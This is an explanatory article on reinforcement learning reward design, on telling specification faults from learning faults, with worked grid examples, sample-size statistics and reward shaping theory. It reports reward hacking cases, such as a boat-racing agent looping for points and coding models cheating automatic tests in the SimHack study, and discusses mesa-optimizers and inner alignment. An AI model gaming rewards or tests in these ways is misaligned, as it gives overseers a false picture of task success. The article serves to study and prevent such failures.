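# When changing the reward does not change the behaviour: finding out whether the specification or the learned policy is at fault

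## How a reward shapes behaviour, and what counts as no change

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns to act in ways that earn more reward. Engineers use it to build programs that play games and control robots, and to refine language models that have already learned to predict text. The designer writes the reward function, the rule that sets the reward for each step or answer during training. It is usually a weighted sum of several reward terms, such as a bonus for finishing the task and a penalty for a side effect.

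Designers seldom get this rule right the first time. They see the trained agent do something they dislike, add a penalty or raise a weight, and train again, and often the agent behaves as it did before. Doubling the penalty sometimes works. In other cases the penalty was already large enough but training failed to change the policy accordingly, so a larger one wastes a run or breaks something else. Telling these cases apart requires a few terms and a way to decide whether the behaviour really stayed the same.

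### A delivery robot and a flower bed

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a garden gate to a front door. The straight path takes three steps and crosses a flower bed on the second step. The path around the bed takes five. The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, here the square it stands on. An *action* is a move it can make, and an *episode* is one delivery.

The designer gives a reward of 10 for arrival and no other reward. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with each reward multiplied by a *discount*, here 0.9, for every step of delay. The straight path therefore has a return of 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, and the path round has 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6. Only the discount makes the faster path's return higher, so it counts as part of the *specification*, meaning everything the designer wrote down for training to maximise.

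A *policy* is the learned rule that turns a state into an action. In most modern systems it is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. The *value* of a state is the average return a policy collects from there onwards. If the half-trained robot crosses the bed on 80% of its deliveries, the value of the gate is 0.8 × 8.1 + 0.2 × 6.6 = 7.8. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return under the specification as written, and here it crosses the bed every time.

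To save the flowers, the designer now adds a penalty for stepping on them.

| Return from the gate | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the bed | 8.1 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Round the bed | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The same terms apply to a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds the next word or piece of a word, and an episode is one finished answer. The reward usually comes once, at the end, from a program that checks the answer or from a second model that predicts how people would rate it.

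### One update, step by step

Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, change the network's weights directly. Just after the designer sets the penalty to 3, the robot still crosses the bed 80% of the time.

1. The robot makes ten deliveries, drawing each action at random according to its current probabilities. Typically eight cross the bed and two go round.
2. The reward function scores them: 5.4 for each crossing, 6.6 for each detour.
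3. The learning algorithm subtracts the batch average, 5.6. What remains is the *advantage*, about −0.2 for a crossing and +0.9 for a detour.
4. The algorithm shifts the weights so that the detour becomes more probable and the crossing less so, each in proportion to its advantage.

Each sampled action adds α · A · ∇log π(a|s) to the weights, where A is the advantage, α is a small step size, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which the weights must move to make action a more probable in state s. If a single weight controlled the choice of route and α were 0.1, the ten changes together would raise the share of deliveries that take the detour from 20% to about 23%. The robot then makes ten new deliveries and the process repeats, hundreds or thousands of times. Real algorithms add refinements, such as GRPO's rescaling of the scores within each group of answers, but the basic steps are the same.

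The reward is used only in the scoring step. Suppose all ten deliveries cross the bed. Every score is 5.4, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. This would be true whether the penalty was 3 or 3,000, because the ten scores would still be equal. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook drawn from small-budget training runs, describes this happening to a 32-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Its loss was exactly zero on 70% of steps because the answers in each group had all earned the same score. The model learned steadily on the remaining 30%.

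No training step copies the reward function into the network. A delivery robot's policy never receives the reward or the rule that computes it, and deleting the reward function after training would not change the robot's deliveries. Training changes the policy's weights through thousands of small updates, each strengthening whatever computation led to an action that scored well. If the robot's detour around the flowers always runs along a white fence, the updates strengthen "follow the fence" just as much as "keep off the flowers".

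Theorems that guarantee convergence to the optimal policy assume, roughly, a separate table entry for every state and action and an agent that keeps trying all of them. Large networks trained on a finite sample of behaviour meet neither condition. Training doesn't require a policy to represent its reward, though a policy may still come to do so. Such a representation is more plausible in language models, because their pretraining text includes a good deal about rewards and graders, and updates can strengthen reasoning about what a grader will reward.

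### Where an edit can drop out

A change to the reward can fail to affect behaviour at any of four stages. First, the old behaviour may still be optimal under the revised objective, as it is in the garden with a penalty of 1 (7.2 against 6.6). Second, the new term may never alter an advantage in the signal that reaches the learning algorithm, because the agent never triggers the term or because rescaling or a stronger term makes its effect negligible. Third, the training updates may point the right way but be too few, or the network may have lost much of its capacity to learn. Fourth, the learned features may not distinguish flowers from lawn, or the network may have picked up a habit that the new term doesn't affect. A failure at the first stage is a specification fault and a failure at any later stage is a learning fault, and a remedy for one seldom helps with the other.

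### What counts as no change

All of this assumes that the behaviour stayed the same. Training return cannot show whether it did, because returns under different reward functions are not comparable. When the designer adds the penalty of 3, the robot's average return immediately drops from 7.8 to 5.6, although its deliveries have not changed. Return can mislead even when the reward function stays the same. Verma trained a model to answer questions with a search engine, and its training reward held at 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

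The quantity to compare is the *behaviour rate*, the share of test episodes or answers in which the behaviour occurs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded the share of sampled answers that cheated the automatic tests at every step of 325 training runs on coding problems. They counted answers produced during training, but an edit is better judged on held-out tests, situations that neither policy met in training. Everything else about the measurement should be identical for both policies, including how they sample their answers, because the sampling method can reverse the result. One of Verma's trained models beat its starting point by 16.7 points when both gave their single most probable answer, but lost to it by 23.6 points when both reasoned at length first.

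Suppose the old policy shows the behaviour in 60 of 500 test answers (12%) and the retrained policy shows it in 50 of 500 (10%). Did editing the reward change the behaviour?

The standard error of a rate p measured on n answers, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). It is about 1.5 points for the 12% and 1.3 for the 10%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 2.0 points, which is as large as the gap. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 2 points to a fall of 6. A fall of 6 points would mean that the edit had halved the behaviour, so 1,000 answers are too few to distinguish a useless edit from a fairly good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) warn that the lack of a statistically significant difference does not demonstrate that there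 is no effect.

How many answers would do? The usual standard is a 5% risk of announcing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance (the *power*) of catching one that is. For each arm of the comparison, meaning each of the two policies, the number is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800.

A test with 500 answers per arm has only about a 17% chance of detecting a true 2-point gap, and the smallest drop from 12% that it detects reliably is a little over 5 points. The free software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) does this calculation. Scores on very small tests can vary widely even when the model stays the same. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports evaluating each of nine models 20 times, and scores on a 30-problem contest varied by up to 15 points with no retraining.

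Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both policies the same questions and analysing the difference question by question. This makes the comparison more precise with little extra work, because hard questions tend to be hard for both policies. In an example where the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, it reduces the variance by a third. Drawing several answers per question also helps, up to a point. In another of Miller's examples, drawing four answers instead of one halves the variance, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

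Ten answers to each of 50 prompts give less information than single answers to 500 prompts, though, and the simple standard error formula overstates their precision. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. He also advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, just to reduce noise. This would be a serious mistake when measuring how often a behaviour occurs. A habit that appears in one answer in ten can vanish when the model always gives its most probable answer, but users will still see it at the normal setting.

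### Why one training run per reward is not enough

The arithmetic so far compares two finished policies. The designer wants to compare two reward functions, which is harder because training twice under the same reward function yields two different policies. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws, determines the order of the training data, the actions the agent samples and any random initial weights, and small early differences can grow during training.

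Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one configuration of a language model three times, varying only the seed, and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They trained by imitation of worked examples, without rewards, but they also measured a behaviour that varied between runs. The share of answers that left out the final line the prompt asked for was 10%, 41% and 3%. Anyone who had changed a reward term between the second run and the third could have mistaken that drop for an effect of the change. Yet the share of reasoning written in Greek, the habit the training was meant to instil, was at its ceiling in all three runs, so the noise in one behaviour is a poor guide to the noise in another.

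The same is true of reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times and recorded the step at which at least half of the answers involved cheating. When they used five runs of a recipe to estimate the median step for the other five, the estimate was off by 24% on average.

More test answers do not reduce the variation between training runs. If σ is the spread of the true behaviour rate from seed to seed, the average rate over s training runs with n test answers each has variance σ²/s + p(1 − p)/(s·n). Raising n shrinks only the second term. With σ at 5 points and one run per arm, the difference between two reward functions has a standard error of about 7 points, even with a million test answers.

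Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured variation from training and from evaluation separately. He trained two kinds of agent on a small grid world, with 30 seeds each, then replayed every finished network three more times with fresh random draws. Detecting a 5-point gap in success rate would take 43 seeds, with both agents trained on each, and evaluating every network three times instead of once would reduce that only to 36. Chance in evaluation mattered more for the yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task. It made up 76% of the variation in that verdict, and replaying the same saved networks reversed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs. A designer who uses a threshold to sort runs into "fixed" and "not fixed" risks the same problem.

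Verma gives the number of seeds needed per arm as n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ²/Δ², where Δ is the gap to detect and σ is the standard deviation between independent runs, not between checkpoints of a single run. If σ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gap takes 16 seeds, a 3-point gap 44, and a 2-point gap 99. Reveron-Fonseca's figure for a 5-point gap is larger because the agents were noisier, and their difference varied by about 12 points from seed to seed.

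Few people can do that many runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 were the norm in the field. In their own experiments on 26 Atari games, the median scores from separate sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could still differ by 20%, so scores from 3 to 10 runs are even less reliable. They recommend reporting an interval instead of a single figure. With very few runs the interval has to be wide. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets it at the mean plus or minus t·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across the n runs and t is 4.3 for three runs and 1.96 for very many. For the three accuracies above, that gives 74% plus or minus 11. Even this interval can be too narrow if the runs happen to agree. In *CRAX*, a 2026 benchmark, 20 seeds gave a wider interval than 3 on two tasks because the first three runs had similar results by chance.

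To test for "no change", the designer chooses the smallest drop in behaviour rate that would matter and trains several seeds under each reward function. The designer concludes that nothing changed only if the interval for the drop lies entirely below that threshold. This takes few runs when the edit was meant to abolish a behaviour. If the penalty should have cut the rate from 12% to 2%, and σ is 5 points, Verma's formula gives four runs per arm, or about six with a correction for small samples. Ruling out a drop from 12% to 10% would take about a hundred runs per arm, but few designers need that precision.

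## Telling a specification fault from a learning fault

If a delivery robot keeps trampling the flowers, its behaviour looks the same whether the penalty is 1, which leaves the route through the flower bed optimal, or 3, which makes another route better. To tell which case applies, the designer works out the optimal policy under the specification as written and checks whether that policy shows the unwanted behaviour. If it does, the specification is at fault, and better training will only make the behaviour more reliable. If it doesn't, the learning is at fault.

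In a small environment a computer can find the optimal policy exactly. A standard method, *value iteration*, keeps an estimate V(s) of the best return available from each state s and repeatedly applies the rule

V(s) ← max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ·V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Once the estimates stop changing, the optimal policy takes whichever action gives the maximum in each state.

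### A pit worth 5 and a pit worth 20

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a browser program for teaching reinforcement learning to undergraduates. An agent starts in the top-left corner of a five-by-five grid. The goal, in the opposite corner, is eight moves away and gives a reward of 10. Two pits, each four moves from the start, normally give a reward of −10. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the episode, and every other move gives a reward of −0.1. The discount factor is 0.95.

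Students can edit these rewards, and a natural experiment is to make the pits pay. On the way to the goal the agent makes seven moves at −0.1 and collects 10 on the eighth, so the return is

10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.98 − 0.60 = 6.38

On the way to a pit with reward R, it makes three moves at −0.1 and collects R on the fourth:

R × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857R − 0.285

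| Pit reward | Return via the goal | Return via the pit | Optimal policy ends in | Trained agent ends in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6.38 | −8.86 | the goal | the goal |
| +5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | the goal | a pit (10 of 10 runs) |
| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | a pit | a pit (10 of 10 runs) |

The agent does the same thing every time at both +5 and +20, but the specification is at fault only at +20. At +5, the agent gives up 2.38 points of return on every delivery into the pit. Jueng admits first reading the +5 result as reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designer never intended.

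The agent settles for 4.00 because of how it learns. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state, estimating the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After each move, the algorithm shifts the entry part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best entry in the next state. The agent takes the action with the highest entry in 70% of its moves and otherwise picks at random. The pits are close, so it soon falls into one, and the entry for that last move goes up. On later visits the entries one move back go up too, until raised entries lead all the way from the start to the pit. The agent then follows them, the pit ends the episode, and the agent hardly ever gets far enough to find the goal. All the training episodes at +5 ended in a pit. On the original grid, the same algorithm learns the route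 to the goal even if every move in training is random.

Setting the two returns equal gives the pit reward at which the optimal policy switches:

R = 10γ⁴ − 0.1 × (1 + γ + γ² + γ³) = 7.774

When the agent is about to step into the pit, the goal is four moves further away than the pit and is worth 7.774 from there. Jueng found the same number by searching for it with value iteration.

A designer can use this threshold to work out which reward edits can change the optimal policy. Suppose the pit's reward is 20 and the designer subtracts a penalty for falling in. A penalty of 10 halves the reward, but the optimal policy still heads for the pit, and it will keep doing so until the penalty passes 12.23. When the pit's reward is already below the threshold, lowering it further, say from +7 to +2 or −100, leaves the optimal route from the start unchanged. If the behaviour changes after such an edit,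 the edit has changed how the agent learns.

Changing the reward can still be worthwhile when the fault is in the learning. Putting the pit back to −10 fixes the +5 agent, even though the optimal route is the same at both values. Better exploration (trying more of the moves the agent doesn't currently prefer) would also fix it. So the designer can fix a learning fault by changing either the reward or the learner, but can fix a specification fault only by changing the reward. At +20, an agent that explored better would just learn sooner that the pit gives the most reward.

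The threshold also depends on where an episode begins. One square beside a pit is three moves from the goal, and from there the pit's reward has to exceed 8.83 before entering it is the better choice. With a pit reward of 8, an optimal agent enters the pit if it starts in the corner but walks to the goal if it starts from that square. The check therefore has to cover the situations in which the unwanted behaviour occurs.

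### When nobody can compute the optimum

Value iteration works on this grid, which has only 25 squares, but it is infeasible for a humanoid robot or a language model, which have far too many states. The verdict at +5 did not need value iteration, because comparing the returns of two routes, 4.00 and 6.38, was enough.

Ng's Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, turn this into a test, using an autonomous helicopter as the example. The designers choose a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) equal to the squared distance between the helicopter's actual and intended positions, and a learning algorithm tries to minimise it in a simulator. The resulting controller flies much worse than a human pilot. If it flies well in the simulator and badly outdoors, the simulator is wrong. Otherwise the designers compute the cost of the human's flying. If the human's cost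 is lower than the controller's, the learning algorithm has failed to minimise the cost. If the controller's cost is equal or lower and it still flies worse, the cost function is at fault. Ng applies the same logic to a pair of spam filters, so the test is not specific to reinforcement learning.

If the human's flight has a lower cost than the learned policy's, this proves that the algorithm missed a better policy. Both faults are present if an unwanted policy with an even lower cost exists, which this comparison can't rule out. The verdict is less certain when the human's cost is higher, which proves only that the cost function ranks these two flights in the wrong order. A third controller might fly very well at a lower cost than either.

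Sometimes a designer can close that gap by working out the most reward the wanted behaviour could get. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case of the boat-racing game CoastRunners in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning. Researchers used the game's score as the reward, and their agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average. It also scored more than any boat could by finishing the course in the normal way, so a better racer could not have changed the conclusion that the reward was at fault. The StarCraft agents in the same collection allow a similar argument. Their reward counted damage to enemy units, including damage to shields that grow back, and the agents let the shields recover. Killing a unit gives the reward for its health and shield once, while letting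 the shield recover gives the reward for the shield again on every cycle.

The fault is less clear in a third story from the collection. In a 2021 contest on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents camped in the early levels and killed monsters instead of going down to fetch the amulet and win. Dharna and colleagues blame the scoring rules, which reward kills, gold and descent. But a player who went all the way down would also kill monsters and collect gold, for many more turns, and might well outscore a camper. In that case camping is a learning fault, and a stronger learner would leave the early levels under the same scoring rules.

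Where no human demonstration exists, a designer can test the reward with a hand-written policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) does this for a simulated humanoid in a benchmark that rewards walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was just finding odd solutions, the researchers scripted two policies, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much as the nine. Since neither policy was learned, the high scores must come from the reward itself. This doesn't show that unnatural movement earns the most, because a natural walk might earn the rest of the available reward. If a natural walk and a backwards hop tied for the highest reward, chance in training would decide which one was learned.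 It makes sense to count a tie as a specification fault, since nothing in the reward favours the wanted behaviour.

One pair of policies gives little evidence for judging a reward function. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that compares a person's preferences among many sets of behaviour with the preferences that the reward function implies. According to the paper's broader impact statement, the metric can mislead if people state preferences they don't really hold.

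### Counting everything that training maximises

All these comparisons go wrong if the designer adds up the reward terms and ignores the rest of the specification. The discount is the easiest part to overlook. With a discount of 0.95, the pit needs a reward of 7.774 to be optimal. At 0.8 the threshold falls to 3.80, so the pit worth 5 becomes optimal, and the learning fault becomes a specification fault even though no reward has changed.

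Many algorithms also add terms of their own, known as regularisers. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm in robotics, adds a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. Suppose the agent on the grid made a single choice between the two routes, with the pit worth 5 and a bonus of weight λ. The best policy would then choose the pit with probability

1 / (1 + e^(2.38/λ))

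which is about 8% when λ is 1 and 38% when λ is 5. No amount of training will bring it lower. Multiplying every reward by ten would all but eliminate the pit, even though it makes no difference to the optimal policy when there is no bonus. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, note that soft actor-critic is particularly sensitive to the scale of the reward, which affects how much it explores.

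Training a language model often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a penalty of weight β, and other things equal, the optimal odds of a behaviour are its starting odds times e^(−Δ/β), where Δ is the amount a new reward term deducts for it. For example, suppose a model opens 95% of its answers with flattery, odds of 19 to 1, and a new term deducts 1 point for it. If β is 1, the optimal odds are still 7 to 1, so a perfectly trained model flatters in 87% of its answers. If β is 0.1, the optimal rate is below 0.1%. A designer who looked only at the new term would blame training for persistent flattery in both cases, but would be wrong when β is 1.

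### Rewards that suit one learner and not another

The optimum settles whether a reward function is correct. Whether it is any use to a particular learner is a separate question. The literature on reward design usually defines the best reward function as

R* = argmax over R of E[ F(A(R)) ]

where A(R) is the policy that learning procedure A produces from reward R, and F is the designer's own measure of success. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) likewise takes the learning algorithm as an input to the problem. It observes that countless reward functions share the same optimal behaviour, and that the choice among them strongly affects how fast an agent learns it.

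Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how much a reward function's results depend on the learner. Their test environment, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on any step unless it ate on the previous one, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Success is the number of steps in a 200-step episode that the agent spends not hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues drew these numbers from nine values and dropped the reward functions that obviously reward the wrong thing, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each, then changed one setting of the algorithm and repeated the training.

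The rankings of reward functions barely carried over from one discount or learning rate to another. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, is 1 if they order every pair the same way and 0 if they agree only as often as chance. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 between discounts of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and was 0.11 between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. A τ of 0.11 means that two reward functions picked at random kept their order only about 56% of the time. One reward function gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. Agents trained on it had roughly 45 to 50 well-fed steps per episode at a discount of 0.8, but between 2 and 10 at 0.99.

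Booth and colleagues then compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions that human experts had written. τ was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for PPO and A2C, which are both policy-gradient methods. With one reward function, DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, accumulated 232,055 well-fed steps over 5,000 episodes of training, while A2C accumulated 107 steps. All 107 reward functions had the right optimal policy, at least when food and water were in adjacent corners. When the optimal policy is right, a gap like that is a learning fault.

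Booth and colleagues scored each agent over all of training, so a reward function that agents learn from slowly ranks low even if they end up behaving well. Changing the discount also changes the optimal policy, so some of the changes in ranking there may come from the specification. The learning-rate result is the cleanest evidence, because the learning rate cannot change which policy is optimal. With ten agents per reward function, chance must reorder some that are about equally good, but the differences held up when Booth and colleagues reran the most extreme cases 1,000 times. They tested only one environment.

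The same paper reports a study of 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. Booth and colleagues then used value iteration to check whether the optimal policy for each reward function was the right one. It was for 83% of the reward functions when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% had a specification fault, even though the grid was tiny. The usual cause was that participants scored each state by how good it seemed and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, since that seemed better than being thirsty, and the optimal policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

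Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of the 22 participants with a usable reward function (68%) had overfitted it, meaning that they had tried and dropped another reward function that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was a margin of 20,000 well-fed steps over 5,000 episodes, which is only four steps per 200-step episode. Some margins were much larger. One participant dropped a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

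Later work by Dierkes and colleagues supports the general point. They trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft with every combination of 100 values of a reward weight and 100 values of an algorithm setting, running each combination ten times. The best weight on distance from the landing pad depended strongly on the algorithm's settings, while the best weight on tilting hardly depended on them and was mostly near zero. Some reward terms may therefore transfer across settings better than others. A simulated humanoid trained with soft actor-critic covered a distance of 6,033 when they tuned rewards and settings together, 5,284 when they tuned only the rewards, and 4,881 when they tuned only the settings. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices in methods that use language models to write and revise reward functions, and found that only four clearly helped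 across tasks and methods.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. This suits the pit grid, where the first reward is used to judge the result and the second can be anything that gets the learner to the goal.

### Outer and inner alignment

AI safety researchers make a similar distinction under different names. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider a trained network that itself searches for outputs that score well on some objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, its internal objective the mesa-objective, and the objective used in training the base objective. The *outer alignment* problem is closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and the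 *inner alignment* problem is closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

A failure of outer alignment is close to a specification fault, but inner alignment failures are a much narrower category than learning faults. The agent that falls into the pit at +5 has a lookup table and nothing that resembles a search, so it has no mesa-objective that could be misaligned. A misaligned mesa-objective can also stay hidden. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and both earn the same reward in training, so comparing returns on the training mazes would not reveal a fault. To detect the mismatch, the designer would have to test the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, using the original reward function.

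Finding out what reward a situation would have received is easy when the reward function is a program. When the rewards were ratings from people, there may be no fact about how they would have rated a situation they never saw, and a rating that nobody gave cannot have shaped the policy. *Outer vs inner misalignment* avoids this problem by classifying failures by their cause. Either the rewards received in training were wrong, or the policy was led astray by inductive biases, the tendencies of the network and algorithm that determine how it generalises. But a failure can have both causes. The reward of 5 for a pit was a mistake, and the agent reaches the goal without that mistake, so the reward is a cause. The optimal policy reaches the goal despite the mistake, so the learner is also a cause. Comparing the learned policy with the optimal one shows only whether better learning alone could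 fix the behaviour, and at +5 it could.

Alex Turner, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, objects to the whole scheme because it assumes that people must first write an objective that captures what they want and then get the system to pursue exactly that objective. Turner thinks both steps are unnecessary and extremely hard. Nobody has managed to write an objective for a real-world task that would be safe to maximise without limit, and a system that pursues a high score has a reason to look for errors in the scoring. In Turner's view, a loss function (the quantity that training minimises, which plays the same role as reward) is a tool for shaping a network, so it doesn't have to describe the goals people want the network to have.

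The pit grid partly supports Turner's argument. Pit rewards of −10 and +5 have the same optimal route but produce agents with opposite behaviour, so anyone who looked only at the optimum would miss the difference. A reward with a bad optimum might also produce a good agent if training stops before the agent finds the exploit. But at a pit reward of +20, all ten agents learned within 600 episodes to find the pit that the optimal policy prefers. A designer who relies on the learner not finding the optimum has to check its behaviour again whenever training gets longer or exploration improves.

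## Reward changes that leave the best policy the same

An edit to the reward can fix a specification fault only if it makes a different policy optimal, and many edits don't. Some leave the optimal policy unchanged in every environment, however large they are. Others change it only once a number passes a threshold, as the pit's reward did at 7.774. If the optimal policy stays the same, even a perfect learner would behave as before.

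### Scaling every reward, or adding a constant

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy stays best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this holds whatever the environment's rules. A designer can rescale the reward this way by accident. In the garden, raising only the flower penalty from 1 to 2 makes the detour optimal. If the designer also raises the delivery reward from 10 to 20, worried that the robot will stop delivering, every reward doubles and the best policy still crosses the bed.

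Adding a constant k to the reward for every step is also harmless if episodes never end, because every policy then gains the same amount, k/(1 − γ). If episodes can end, one that lasts T steps gains

k × (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

and the policy has a say in T. Suppose the flower penalty is 3, so that the detour is optimal by 6.6 to 5.4, and the designer adds a cost of 1 per step to make the robot hurry. The cost comes to 2.7 on the straight path and 4.1 on the detour. The returns are now 2.7 and 2.5, and the optimal robot tramples the flowers again. A bonus has the opposite problem. At 2 per step, a robot that never arrives collects 20 in total, while the detour earns 14.8.

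If a language model gets one reward per answer, adding the same constant to every answer's reward leaves the best policy the same, but adding a constant for every word changes which answer length is best.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add small rewards for progress, so that the agent doesn't have to stumble on the goal by chance. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, retells a famous failure from 1998, when an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received rewards for progress and learned to ride in circles collecting them. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that cannot do this. The designer attaches a score Φ(s), called the potential, to each state, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

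F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof takes a few lines. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps only γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode never ends and the scores stay within fixed limits, the discount makes γ^T·Φ(s_T) approach zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀).

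Now let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. Every path that begins this way starts from s, so

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the same quantity with the added rewards. The amount subtracted is the same for every action available in s, so the actions keep their ranking, and the best one stays best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list what else follows. The value of s also falls by Φ(s), so every advantage is exactly what it was before. A policy-gradient method that knew the exact advantages would make the same updates with the shaping as without it.

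In the garden, let Φ be −3 on the flower bed and 0 everywhere else, with no other penalty. The robot receives −2.7 when it steps onto the bed on the second step and +3 when it steps off on the third. After discounting, these are worth −2.43 and +2.43, so the return from crossing is still 8.1. A designer might well choose this form because the theorem shows that it is safe, but by the same theorem it cannot remove a behaviour that is already optimal.

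The shaping reward for a single step can look alarming. If Φ is minus the distance to the door, a robot that stands still at distance 10 receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step, which seems to reward idling. Over an endless episode, the discounted sum of these rewards is 10, the same total that a robot gets from shaping if it goes straight to the door.

The guarantee has conditions, and designers break them easily.

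The term γ^T·Φ(s_T) remains when an episode ends, and it differs between policies that finish at different times or in different places, so Φ has to be zero in every state that ends an episode. The obvious potential, one that rises towards the goal, breaks this rule. If Φ is 0 at the gate and 10 at the door, and the flower penalty is 3, shaping adds 7.3 to the straight path and 5.9 to the detour. The totals become 12.7 and 12.5, so crossing is optimal again. The cost of 1 per step caused the same reversal because it is the same as shaping with a potential of 10 in every state, including the door, which adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 on every step. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) classes constant shifts as a special case of potential shaping.

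The γ in the formula must be the learner's discount factor. If a designer leaves it out, the learner loses 3 in reward for entering the bed and gains 3 for leaving it. The gain comes a step later and is discounted more, so crossing the bed now lowers the return by a net 0.27.

Φ may change during training, as long as the same score is used on arriving in a state and on leaving it, but it must not depend on the policy. If Φ is computed from the agent's current policy, for instance from its own value estimates, the leftover −Φ(s₀) differs between policies and can change their ranking. Bahrpeyma warns against claiming any invariance in the original environment in that case. The warning matters for GRPO, whose rescaling depends on the current policy.

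Φ must not depend on the action either, unless the agent corrects for it. If it does, the shift is −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions in the same state. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action. Researchers have made this mistake. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any reward into a potential that depends on state, action and time, and a later paper that showed the conversion can change the optimal policy.

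Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of reward added to transitions changes the optimal policy in some environment. In a particular environment, though, many other additions, such as the flower penalty of 1, leave the optimal policy the same.

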